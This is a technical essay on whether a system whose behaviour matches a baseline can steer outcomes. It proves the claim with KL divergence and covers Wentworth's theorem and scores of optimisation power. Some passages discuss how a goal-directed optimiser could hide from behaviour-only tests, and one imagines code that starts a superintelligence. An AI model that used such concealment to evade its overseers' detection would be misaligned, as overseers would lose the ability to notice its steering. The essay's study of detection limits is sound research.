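# The data-processing argument that behaviour matching a baseline has no optimisation power

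## What the claim says

The data-processing argument is a probabilistic argument about systems that may be steering the world towards some end. It compares a suspect system with a baseline, meaning a system that steers nothing. If the suspect's behaviour has exactly the same probability distribution as the baseline's, then, under certain conditions, every result of that behaviour also has the same probability under both systems. However strongly the suspect wants an outcome, and however carefully it has planned for it, it has not made that outcome more probable. It therefore has no optimisation power, which here means power to move outcomes away from where the baseline would have left them. The argument is named after the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. *Information theory in Lean* (Luccioli, 2025) explains that processing the data that two distributions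 produce cannot make the distributions easier to distinguish.

The claim matters most to people who have only behaviour as evidence. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the moves of a triangle on a small grid with four coloured balloons to compute the probability that the triangle is an agent pursuing a balloon rather than a device reacting to whatever is in front of it. The calculation starts at even odds and compares how well each description predicts the moves. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the result was that it was almost certainly a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related score. One of its examples is a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction.

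A test that reads only behaviour must return each verdict at the same rate for two systems whose behaviour has the same distribution, and a better test on the same data does not help. An optimiser could therefore, in principle, hide completely from such tests. The question is whether it could do that and still affect outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) counted an outcome as highly optimised when it would be very improbable without an optimiser, which makes such outcomes strong evidence that an optimiser is present. The data-processing argument deals with the opposite extreme, where behaviour gives no evidence of an optimiser, and implies that the optimiser has then had no effect either.

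### A garden and a rival

A gardener goes away for the two weeks before a village show and leaves some prize tomatoes with a neighbour, who is also entering tomatoes. Each morning the neighbour either waters the plants or doesn't, and each evening checks whether the soil is dry or damp.

The neighbour's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history and the latest action; here it covers the weather, the soil and the drainage. Both definitions follow Orseau and colleagues. A policy in this sense is only a set of probabilities, so a spiteful neighbour and a machine have the same policy if they water with the same probabilities after the same histories.

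A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run, in this case fourteen mornings and fourteen evenings. With two possible actions and two possible observations a day, there are 4¹⁴ of them, or about 268 million. The policy π and the environment μ together fix the probability of each one, by multiplication:

P(trajectory) = π(a₁) × μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

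where a₁ is the first morning's action, o₁ the first evening's observation, and so on.

The record is whatever an observer has, and it may contain much less than the trajectory. If the gardener has only a water meter to read, the record is fourteen entries of "watered" or "not watered", with nothing about the soil.

The outcome is the feature of the world that someone might want to steer. Here, it is whether the plants are alive when the gardener comes home. The outcome rule gives the probability of each outcome for a given trajectory. For example, plants might have a 90% chance of survival if they never stood dry for more than two evenings in a row, and a 30% chance otherwise, because slugs and heat also affect survival. An outcome statistic is any number that can be computed from the distribution of outcomes, such as the overall chance of survival.

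The baseline is a house-sitter with no interest in the show, who looked after the same garden last summer. The sitter watered with probability 0.8 after a dry evening and 0.2 after a damp one. If each of the 268 million trajectories is as probable with the rival in charge as it was with the sitter, and the outcome rule has not changed, then the tomatoes survive equally often, even if the rival hoped they would die.

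### Joint and marginal distributions

Much depends on which variables have the same distribution. One example involves the soil on a particular evening, which is equally likely to be dry or damp, and the sitter's choice the next morning.

| | Waters | Does not water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil dry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Soil damp | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution of soil and watering, which gives a probability to each combination. The totals are the marginal distributions, which describe the soil alone and the watering alone. Adding along a row or column of the joint distribution gives a marginal one, but the marginals don't determine the joint distribution. A rival who ignores the soil and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to water has 0.25 in each of the four inner cells and the same totals as the sitter. The two look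 identical on the water meter, but the coin-tosser leaves a dry plant without water half the time, compared with one time in five for the sitter.

Behaviour matches a baseline when it has exactly the same distribution, so a claim that they match must specify the variables. The coin-tossing rival matches the sitter on watering and on soil separately, but the joint distribution of the two is different.

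### Two measures of difference

Information theorists have many ways to say how far apart two distributions P and Q are. The argument uses two of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that P and Q give, with the average taken under P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event E:

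TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose coin P lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin Q with probability 0.6. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.332 − 0.200 = 0.132 bits.

Swapping the coins gives about 0.151 bits, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The total variation distance is simpler. The coins' probabilities of heads differ by 0.2, as do their probabilities of tails, so the distance is 0.2. It determines how well someone can tell the coins apart from a single toss. If a friend picks one of the two at random and tosses it once, the best strategy is to guess P on heads and Q on tails, which succeeds 60% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing.

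The two measures can differ greatly. If a two-headed coin replaces Q, the total variation distance from P is still 0.2, but D(P‖Q) becomes infinite, because a single tail rules out the two-headed coin. Both measures are zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so either can be used to test whether two systems are matched.

Some scores for goal-directedness use the same arithmetic. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that picks a side at random scores 0, and one that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. In this example, the score is the KL divergence of the mouse's choice from a fair coin toss, with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

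KL divergence can also be measured over whole trajectories instead of single choices. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) reports divergences between the trajectory distributions of eight AI models on 988 simulated household tasks. Each model solved the tasks, every model then scored every trajectory, and the scores gave a symmetric version of the divergence for each of the 28 pairs. Only the actions need to be scored, because when two policies run in the same environment, the environment's factors cancel out of the ratio P/Q and leave only the action probabilities.

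### Two versions of the claim

Here τ denotes a trajectory and y an outcome, P denotes probabilities under the suspect's policy, and Q denotes probabilities under the baseline. The claim has two versions, which rely on different assumptions.

The joint version assumes that P(τ, y) = Q(τ, y) for every trajectory τ and outcome y. Summing over trajectories gives the marginal distribution of outcomes, so P(y) = Q(y) for every outcome.

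This is partly circular, because the outcome is already among the things that match. But the joint version is still useful to an observer with a rich record. If the notebook on the garden includes the size, colour and ripeness of every tomato, then a match on the whole notebook is also a match on anything one could compute from it. The gardener does not need to guess whether the rival was aiming at dead plants, small fruit or fruit that ripened a week too late for the judges.

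The trajectory version asks for less from the record. Only the trajectories have to match, P(τ) = Q(τ), but the suspect and the baseline must also share an outcome rule K(y | τ). Again P(y) = Q(y) follows for every outcome. This is where the data-processing inequality comes in, with the outcome rule as the processing:

D(P(y)‖Q(y)) ≤ D(P(τ)‖Q(τ))

The trajectory version is more useful than the other, but also easier to misuse. It covers outcomes that nobody has observed, including ones years away. But it assumes that the same trajectory gives the same chance of each outcome whoever produced it, and observing the trajectory cannot confirm this. Suppose the rival puts salt in the watering can. Every watering and soil reading can match the sitter's, and the plants still die, because the same trajectory now gives them a lower chance of survival.

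In both versions, the equations rule out a difference in the distribution of outcomes between a matched suspect and the baseline. They place no limit on the suspect's motives, so it may still have goals, plans and a strong wish to conceal them.

### What has to hold

The salt example fails the condition that outcomes lie inside the record. That condition requires either that the outcome is one of the matched variables, or that the matched variables determine its probabilities in the same way for suspect and baseline. MacDermott and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their own score for goal-directedness, which depends heavily on the choice of variables and can be misleadingly low for a system aimed at something nobody measured. They conclude that a system may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is.

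Equality also has to be exact, which observation alone can rarely establish. A gardener couldn't observe enough fortnights in a lifetime to estimate 268 million probabilities, and even the measurements in *Agent Behavior Maps* have standard errors. When people know that two distributions are equal, they usually know it from how the system was built. Near-equality is sometimes enough, depending on what is nearly equal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores if they take different actions at the start, because they then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

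The environment must also stay fixed. A trajectory distribution depends on both the policy and the environment, so a match in one environment does not guarantee a match in another. If the soil never stayed dry for five evenings in a row in either summer, the match is no evidence of what the rival would do in a drought.

The last condition, a suitable baseline, is the hardest to state precisely. The whole claim is relative to that baseline, so if the sitter was also secretly entering the show, a perfect match with the sitter is not reassuring. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which the reader may take as what happens if nobody acts or as what happens under some default action. One commenter on the essay objected that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. In the garden, the matched rival has no power over the tomatoes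 relative to the sitter, but relative to a garden that nobody waters, the rival and the sitter may both have a great deal of power, and exactly the same amount.

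## The proof, worked on a delivery robot with two routes

A delivery robot carries parcels, one at a time, from a depot to a repair shop. It can go by the canal path, where 90% of parcels arrive on time, or by the high street, where 60% do. The baseline robot chooses by tossing a fair coin. With only one decision per run, the trajectory τ is just the route. The outcome y is "on time" or "late", and the two percentages make up the outcome rule K(y | τ). Multiplying each route's probability by its success rate gives the baseline's joint distribution:

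| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| High street | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

A second robot, the planner, has a much larger computer. Before each delivery it simulates thousands of journeys and ranks the routes against some goal of its own, but it still takes the canal path exactly half the time. According to the claim, 75% of its parcels must also arrive on time.

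### From a match to equal outcomes

The joint version starts from P(τ, y) = Q(τ, y). For any outcome y:

P(y) = Σ P(τ, y), adding over all trajectories τ

= Σ Q(τ, y), because each term is equal by assumption

= Q(y).

In the table, this means that if the four inner cells are the same for both robots, the column totals are too. Outcome statistics then match as well, since each is computed from P(y). If the shop charges £4 for every late parcel, both robots cost their owner £1 per delivery on average. The joint version also covers quantities that involve both the route and the outcome. For example, 80% of each robot's late parcels came by the high street.

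The trajectory version assumes only that P(τ) = Q(τ) and that both systems share the outcome rule. It needs one extra line:

P(τ, y) = P(τ) K(y | τ) = Q(τ) K(y | τ) = Q(τ, y).

The middle step uses the match, and the steps on either side use the shared rule. Together, these steps give the assumption of the joint version, and the rest of the proof is the same. For the planner, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

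This calculation doesn't depend on how the planner arrived at its even split. Its simulations would matter if they predicted which mornings the canal path would be blocked and the planner took the high street on those mornings. More than 90% of its canal parcels would then arrive on time, so it would no longer share the baseline's outcome rule.

### The data-processing inequality

So far the proof has not used KL divergence. The data-processing inequality is another way to get the same result, and it also limits how far a suspect's outcomes can diverge from the baseline's when its behaviour doesn't match.

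A third robot takes the canal path 80% of the time. Its on-time rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, nine percentage points above the baseline.

The proof of the inequality uses two facts about KL divergence. One is that it is never negative. Cover (1994), in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, derives this from the shape of the logarithm, which curves downwards, so that the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Taking the sums over every x with P(x) > 0,

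−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (Q(x) / P(x)) ≤ log₂ Σ Q(x) ≤ log₂ 1 = 0.

Equality holds only when P and Q are the same distribution.

The other fact is the chain rule. The probability of a trajectory and an outcome together is the probability of the trajectory times the probability of the outcome given the trajectory. The ratio of P to Q therefore splits into two factors, and its logarithm into two terms. Averaging those terms under P gives

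D(P(τ, y)‖Q(τ, y)) = D(P(τ)‖Q(τ)) + Σ P(τ) D(P(y | τ)‖Q(y | τ)).

The same joint probability also splits in the opposite order, with the outcome first:

D(P(τ, y)‖Q(τ, y)) = D(P(y)‖Q(y)) + Σ P(y) D(P(τ | y)‖Q(τ | y)).

In the first expansion, the last term is zero, because P(y | τ) and Q(y | τ) are both K(y | τ). In the second, the last term is an average of KL divergences, so it is at least zero. Both expansions have the same left-hand side, and therefore

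D(P(y)‖Q(y)) ≤ D(P(τ)‖Q(τ)).

If the trajectories match, the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side cannot be negative, so it is zero as well, and the outcome distributions are equal.

For the robot that favours the canal path, the divergence over routes is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.278 bits,

and over outcomes it is

0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.75) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.034 bits.

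The missing 0.244 bits are the last term of the second expansion. They measure how much the route still distinguishes the two robots once an observer knows whether the parcel was late. For instance, half of this robot's late parcels came by the canal path, compared with a fifth of the baseline's.

| Robot | Takes the canal path | On time | Divergence over routes (bits) | Divergence over outcomes (bits) |
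|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the canal path | 80% | 84% | 0.278 | 0.034 |
| Always takes the canal path | 100% | 90% | 1 | 0.105 |

Cover notes that KL divergence is also the rate at which errors fall in a statistical test, so these numbers determine how many deliveries it takes to detect a robot that steers. After n deliveries, the chance that a good test mistakes the baseline for the canal-favouring robot falls roughly as 2 to the power −nD. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 72 deliveries for an observer who sees the routes, and about 580 for one who sees only the arrival times. For the planner D is zero, so no number of deliveries is enough.

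The chain rule also applies to real trajectories, which have many steps. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper about training one policy to imitate another, uses it to split the divergence between two trajectory distributions into a sum over steps. Each term compares the two policies' action probabilities in a given situation, averaged over the situations the first policy reaches. The environment's factors cancel, so they add no terms to the sum. If the canal-favouring robot makes 20 deliveries in a week, choosing afresh each time, its weekly divergence over routes is 20 × 0.278, or about 5.6 bits.

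Since none of the terms can be negative, the total is zero only if every term is zero. A suspect therefore matches the baseline's trajectories if and only if it gives its actions the same probabilities as the baseline does in every situation it has some chance of reaching. What it would do in situations it never reaches doesn't affect the match.

### Bits of optimisation over a distance

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the inequality in a theory of agents. The background is his LessWrong essay *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), which models the world as a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. When someone plans a party, for example, the layers might be snapshots of the world at each moment between the planning and the party. The essay treats agents as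 things that steer what is far away from them. Without that restriction, even a rock could count as optimising for whatever it happens to do.

Wentworth's theorem is that bits of optimisation can only be lost over a distance. It compares two distributions over the whole graph, one with the optimiser at work and the other a reference. The number of bits of optimisation at a layer is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second at that layer. Writing M₀ for the optimiser's actions and M₁, M₂ and so on for the layers beyond, the theorem is

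D(P(Mᵢ₊₁)‖Q(Mᵢ₊₁)) ≤ D(P(Mᵢ)‖Q(Mᵢ)).

The assumption is that only the optimiser differs between the two cases, so each layer depends on the previous one in the same way under P and Q. The proof is the pair of expansions above, with Mᵢ in place of the trajectory and Mᵢ₊₁ in place of the outcome.

Suppose we add a further layer to the delivery robot example, in which the shop finishes a repair the same day with probability 0.8 if the part arrives on time and 0.3 if it is late. The shop then finishes 67.5% of repairs the same day with the coin-tossing robot and 72% with the canal-favouring robot. The divergence falls from 0.278 bits over routes to 0.034 over arrivals and about 0.007 over repairs. The planner has zero bits at every layer, so the data-processing argument is the special case of Wentworth's theorem in which the optimiser starts with zero bits.

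One reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, so a player can send 36 million bits in an hour. Suppose the player wants every character in the game to die at the same moment. The player can make this certain only if random inputs would have caused it with probability at least 2 to the power −36,000,000. Wentworth agreed with this reading. Other readers objected that a game nobody is playing receives no inputs, rather than random ones, and that with that as the reference distribution the divergence can be infinite. The theorem holds for any reference distribution, so choosing a sensible one is a separate problem.

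### Objections to the theorem

One commenter pointed out that the theorem was not new. Cover and Thomas (2006) prove it in section 4.4 of *Elements of Information Theory* for Markov chains, which are processes where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. They present it as a form of the second law of thermodynamics. In their example, if Canada and England redistribute wealth under the same tax system, their distributions of wealth become more alike over time. Cover lists versions of the theorem going back to 1959. Wentworth replied that an earlier proof had seemed likely, but that finding it in a book already on the shelf was unexpected.

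The physical law is usually about entropy, which measures how spread out a single distribution is. Cover shows that a Markov chain is guaranteed never to lower entropy, from any starting distribution, only if it leaves a uniform distribution uniform. Divergence between two distributions, however, never rises in any Markov chain. The coin-tossing robot's routes have an entropy of 1 bit, but its arrivals have only 0.81 bits because most parcels are on time. Someone who took this drop in entropy as a sign of optimisation would wrongly conclude that the coin toss had steered the parcels. Measuring divergence from the baseline avoids that mistake.

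The same commenter pointed out that some arrows in Wentworth's layered diagram run back from later layers to earlier ones, which the proof does not allow for. The commenter's extreme case was a chain in which M₀ affects M₂ and M₂ affects M₁, and the comment left readers to find numbers for which the proof fails. The repair shop example supplies such numbers if M₀ is the route, M₂ the arrival and M₁ the repair, so that the labels put the repair before the arrival that affects it. The proof then requires the probability of an on-time arrival, given a same-day repair, to be equal under both robots, but it is about 0.89 with the coin-tosser and 0.93 with the robot that favours the canal path. The conclusion fails too, since the divergence rises from 0.007 bits at M₁ to 0.034 at M₂.

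Wentworth answered that the direction of the arrows should not matter, because reversing every arrow in a simple chain gives another correct description of the same distribution. The reversed description is correct, but the proof compares two distributions, and after the reversal they no longer share the rule that leads from one layer to the next. Cover had dealt with the same puzzle in physics. A Markov chain run backwards is still a Markov chain, but divergence does not also fall towards the past, because the two reversed chains have different transition probabilities.

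The commenter suggested requiring every variable in a layer to come after every variable in the previous layer. Arrows must also not skip layers. For example, if the shop could see the robot's route and scheduled repairs accordingly, the arrival time alone would not determine the probability of a same-day repair. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) proves generalisations of the second law for a class of models whose causal arrows all point to the future. The theorem therefore still holds for properly ordered layers, but the objection shows that the layers cannot be drawn arbitrarily.

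A commenter called tailcalled raised a different problem, about agents that act, see what happens and act again. In Wentworth's picture, influence only runs outwards from the agent. Wentworth replied that the picture extends easily to two-way interaction, and that this was the right way to model agents. The data-processing argument depends on this extension. The coin-tossing rival in the garden matches the house-sitter on waterings alone, so a first layer containing only the waterings shows zero divergence. But the rival leaves dry plants without water more often, so the rule from waterings to plant health differs even though the garden is the same. Making the first layer the whole trajectory, including observations, solves the problem.

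Another doubt was whether the world outside an optimiser can stay the same when some actions change how other agents behave. Suppose a robot sends messages that persuade the dispatcher to give it the best loading bay. If those messages are part of the trajectory, the shared outcome rule already accounts for the dispatcher's response, because a baseline robot that sent the same messages would get the same bay. The assumption of a shared rule fails only if the robot influences the dispatcher in some way that the trajectory leaves out.

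The last objection is that a few bits of optimisation can have very large effects. A commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then optimises the whole world. By Wentworth's measure this is a fairly small amount of optimisation, because the chance of typing those lines at random is not very small. If 20 binary keystrokes were enough, random typing would produce them about once in a million attempts, and typing them deliberately would count as 20 bits, however much the program then did.

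Wentworth accepted this, but replied that the sender would need more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal. If the program accepted any one of 1,024 goals, for example, specifying one would take another 10 bits. Wentworth told another reader that the theorem covers only the optimisation done by the optimiser in question, not that done by other things in its environment.

The reply is a good defence of bits as a measure of steering. It is much less reassuring about consequences, since 20 bits can turn a one-in-a-million catastrophe into a certainty. A suspect that matches the baseline has no bits of optimisation power. It might still type the fatal lines, but only as often as the baseline would.

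### Different behaviour, same outcomes

The converse of the claim is false, because a suspect can match the baseline's outcomes without matching its behaviour. Suppose roadworks slow the canal path until only 60% of parcels sent along it arrive on time, the same as on the high street. A robot that always takes the canal path now diverges from the coin-tosser by one bit over routes, but its parcels are on time just as often. In the second expansion, all of the divergence is in the last term, which compares the routes once the outcome is known.

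The routes don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Suppose the original success rates still hold, but there is also a path through the park that the baseline never uses, with an on-time rate of 75%. A robot that always takes this path has the same on-time rate as the baseline, although anyone who sees it in the park once can tell that it isn't the baseline. Its divergence from the baseline is infinite over routes but zero over outcomes.

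With only the original two routes, the converse does hold. A robot that takes the canal path with probability p has an on-time rate of 0.6 + 0.3p, which is 0.75 only when p is one half. But this depends on having as many outcomes as routes. The garden has 268 million trajectories and only two outcomes, alive or dead. Equal survival imposes a single equation on 268 million probabilities, so many different policies satisfy it.

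How much of the divergence remains depends on the outcome rule. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) examines rules under which some of it is always lost, and ways to measure the loss. One of these measures uses total variation distance. Between the canal-favouring robot and the baseline, this distance is 0.3 over routes and 0.09 over outcomes. The route distance has been multiplied by 0.3, which is the gap between the two routes' success rates. If the canal path always succeeded and the high street always failed, this factor would be 1 and an arrival time would reveal the route. When the roadworks make the two success rates equal, the factor is 0.

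Much of a body's effect on its surroundings fades in this way. johnswentworth gives the example of hair and skin bumping into air molecules, which has almost no effect far away except through a few summary quantities such as temperature and pressure. The same essay adds that any goal about distant outcomes can be translated into a goal about actions, by scoring each action by its expected results. For a robot that cares only about punctuality, the canal path scores 0.9 and the high street 0.6. The reverse translation does not always work. For example, a robot that prefers the canal path for its own sake may, after the roadworks, have no effect on punctuality.

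An investigator who finds that a robot's routes differ from the baseline's still has to check whether the difference affects the deliveries. Equal on-time rates don't show that everything else is unchanged, since a robot that goes through the park may be frightening the ducks. If the robot's behaviour differs from the baseline's at all, then the route itself has a different distribution, and anyone who cares about the route can count it as an outcome.

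## What counts as zero: a marble in a box with sixteen slots

So far, "no optimisation power" has meant zero KL divergence from the baseline. Researchers have proposed several other measures, and one of the best known gives a positive score to a system that matches its baseline exactly.

Wentworth explained bits of optimisation with a marble in a box that has sixteen slots. After an ordinary shake the marble is equally likely to be in any of them, and this is the baseline Q. If someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side, again with equal probability. Then

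D(P‖Q) = 4 × 1/4 × log₂((1/4) / (1/16)) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Each bit halves the number of slots where the marble could be. If the person gives the box a second ordinary shake instead, all sixteen slots are still equally likely, so the divergence is 0 bits.

The other measures also depend on what the person wants. Suppose the slots are numbered 1 to 16, with 13 to 16 on the lower side, and the person wins the number of the marble's slot in pounds.

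### Four scores for the same shake

The simplest alternative to KL divergence is the change in expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how good it is, here the winnings in pounds, and the measure compares two averages:

ΔU = Σ P(y) u(y) − Σ Q(y) u(y)

An ordinary shake wins £8.50 on average and the tilt wins £14.50. The tilt therefore scores +6 and a second ordinary shake scores 0.

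Scott Garrabrant's measure appeared in August 2023, in the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. It treats KL divergence as the amount of disturbance an action causes, and gives credit only for the least disturbance that would have done as much good:

G(P) = min D(Q‖R), over all distributions R with expected utility at least as high as P's

The baseline Q comes first in this divergence, so D(Q‖P) is infinite for the tilt, which leaves twelve slots empty. But a distribution that puts the marble in slot 16 about 68% of the time, and occasionally in each of the other slots, also wins £14.50 on average, and its divergence is only 1.67 bits. No other distribution reaches that average with a smaller divergence, so the tilt scores 1.67. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest divergence needed to bring expected utility back to the baseline's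 level. A second ordinary shake scores 0, because the baseline itself reaches the same average with zero divergence.

Yudkowsky's score, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs only a ranking of the outcomes:

S(y) = −log₂ Q(an outcome at least as good as y)

A marble in slot 16 scores 4 bits, because an ordinary shake does that well one time in sixteen. Slot 15 scores 3 bits, slot 14 about 2.4, and slot 1 scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging S over the outcomes the action leads to. The tilt averages 2.85 bits, and the second ordinary shake averages 1.23 bits even though it leaves the odds of each slot unchanged.

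### Where the 1.23 bits come from

No slot has a negative score and only the worst slot scores zero, so the average over all sixteen has to be positive. The k-th best slot scores log₂(16/k), which gives

average = (1/16) Σ log₂(16/k) = 4 − log₂(16!)/16 ≈ 4 − 2.77 = 1.23 bits.

With two slots the average would be 0.5 bits, and with eight it would be 1.09. As the number of slots grows, the average approaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, because the probability of doing at least as well becomes uniform between 0 and 1, and −log₂ of a uniform random number averages 1/ln 2. Ties in the ranking lower the average. If the person cares only whether the marble is on the lower side, a quarter of ordinary shakes score 2 bits and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.5.

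Statisticians use the same formula for the S-value of an experiment, which is −log₂ of its p-value. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020) explains that a valid p-value is uniformly distributed if the hypothesis is true, and that a "conservative" one tends to be larger. The marble's tail probabilities are conservative in this sense because they can only be multiples of 1/16, so the average S-value is 1.23 rather than 1.44.

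One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the score resembles a p-value. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though an unoptimised world produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because the score measures only how surprising a result would be without an optimiser, and the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the result would be with one.

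Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, notes that the middle state in a ranking scores one bit. A randomly chosen state has an even chance of ranking above it, so in some sense the default amount of optimisation is one bit. (This is the median. The mean is higher because a few states have very high scores.) Altair would have expected the average state to score zero and the worst to score less than zero, and compares the problem of where to put zero to voltage, where only differences between two points are meaningful.

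### Subtracting the baseline's average

The repair is to take away what the baseline scores against itself:

S*(P) = Σ P(y) S(y) − Σ Q(y) S(y)

The tilt now scores 2.85 − 1.23 = 1.62 bits, and the second ordinary shake scores 0.

The closest published version is "counterfactual optimization", in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023). It takes how far a run climbs the ranking (final score minus starting score) and subtracts the average climb over a set of starting conditions, because some systems move up or down the ranking by default. A marble that starts in slot 1 climbs 1.23 bits on average in an ordinary shake, which would look like optimisation without the second subtraction.

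Subtracting the same amount from every action cannot change which of two actions scores higher. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that, in Altair's version, picking the agent with the most counterfactual optimisation is therefore the same as picking the one with the highest expected score at the end. The repair only moves the zero, but the data-processing argument depends on the zero being in the right place. When a suspect's outcomes match the baseline's, any measure computed from the two distributions gives the suspect the same number as the baseline. We can conclude that the suspect has no optimisation power only if that number is zero.

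On some measures, zero means complete success. *Goal-Directed Optimisation Requires Information* (2026) argues that moving towards a goal distribution is a more intuitive aim than moving away from a reference distribution, and defines a policy's loss as the KL divergence of the goal from what the policy achieves. If the goal is for the marble to be equally likely to land in each of slots 13 to 16, the tilt has zero loss and an ordinary shake has a loss of 2 bits. A matched suspect has the same 2-bit loss as the baseline, so again we have to subtract one from the other to get zero power.

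### What a score of zero implies

A device whose behaviour matches the baseline scores zero on all four measures, using the repaired version of Yudkowsky's. KL divergence is the only one for which a score of zero implies a match. If one device drops the marble into slot 8 or slot 9 with equal probability, and another does the same with slots 1 and 16, average winnings are £8.50 with either device. An ordinary shake has the same average, although neither device matches its distribution.

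| Where the marble goes | KL divergence (bits) | Change in expected utility (£) | Garrabrant (bits) | Yudkowsky, repaired (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any slot (ordinary shake) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slots 13 to 16 | 2 | +6 | +1.67 | +1.62 |
| Slots 1 to 4 | 2 | −6 | −0.84 | −1.09 |
| Slot 8 or 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Slot 1 or 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.77 |

The last device makes slot 16 eight times as probable as before, but two of the measures give it a score of zero. Yudkowsky's repaired score is nonzero for both devices, but it is zero in other cases, such as when a marble lands in slot 10 about 81% of the time and slot 11 the rest.

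Winnings that match the baseline are therefore weak evidence for an investigator who doesn't know what a suspect wants. The investigator could repeat the check with other utility functions. If a function gives 1 to a single slot and 0 to the others, ΔU is the change in that slot's probability. Fifteen such checks are enough to establish a match, because the probabilities must sum to 1. KL divergence checks all sixteen slots with one number, but it ignores direction, so a tilt towards the worst four slots gets the same 2 bits as a tilt towards the best four.

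### The 2023 impossibility result

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is about whether any measure could do for optimisation what Shannon's bits did for information. It lists six formal conditions and evaluates the existing proposals against them.

| Condition | What it requires | Garrabrant | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score | Yes | No |
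| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Zero | The score is zero whenever expected utility equals the baseline's | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | Yes | No |
| Convex-linearity | A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities | No | Yes |

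The scaling and translation conditions are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. An earlier idea of Wentworth's equates bits with units of utility, so the tilt would count as 6 bits if the winnings were measured in pounds and 600 if they were measured in pence. A 2012 proposal by Altair, adapted to this setting, divides the change in expected utility by the original expected utility. That gives the tilt a score of 6/8.5, or about 0.71, but only about 0.06 if every slot pays an extra £100.

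By Proposition 1, a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the change in expected utility divided by a positive scale, which may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst slots, for instance, gives the tilt a score of 6/15 = 0.4. A reader of the first post suggested two other scales that also fit this form: the standard deviation of the baseline's winnings, which gives 1.30, and the greatest possible improvement, which gives 0.8.

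This becomes an impossibility result only with a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. The sequel treats Proposition 1 as moderately strong evidence that nothing meets all seven, but leaves open whether a cleverly chosen scale might. That seems about right. The formal part also needs a small correction, because the six conditions are consistent only if they exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value. Suppose such functions are included, and we multiply all the utilities by smaller and smaller numbers. The scaling condition keeps the score fixed, but in the limit every outcome is equally good and the zero condition makes the score 0. Continuity would then force every score to be 0, which contradicts monotonicity.

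Garrabrant's measure meets every condition except convex-linearity (Proposition 2). If a coin toss decides between the tilt and an ordinary shake, the expected gain halves to £3, but the score more than halves, from 1.67 bits to 0.32. The measure therefore cannot be an average of scores for individual slots.

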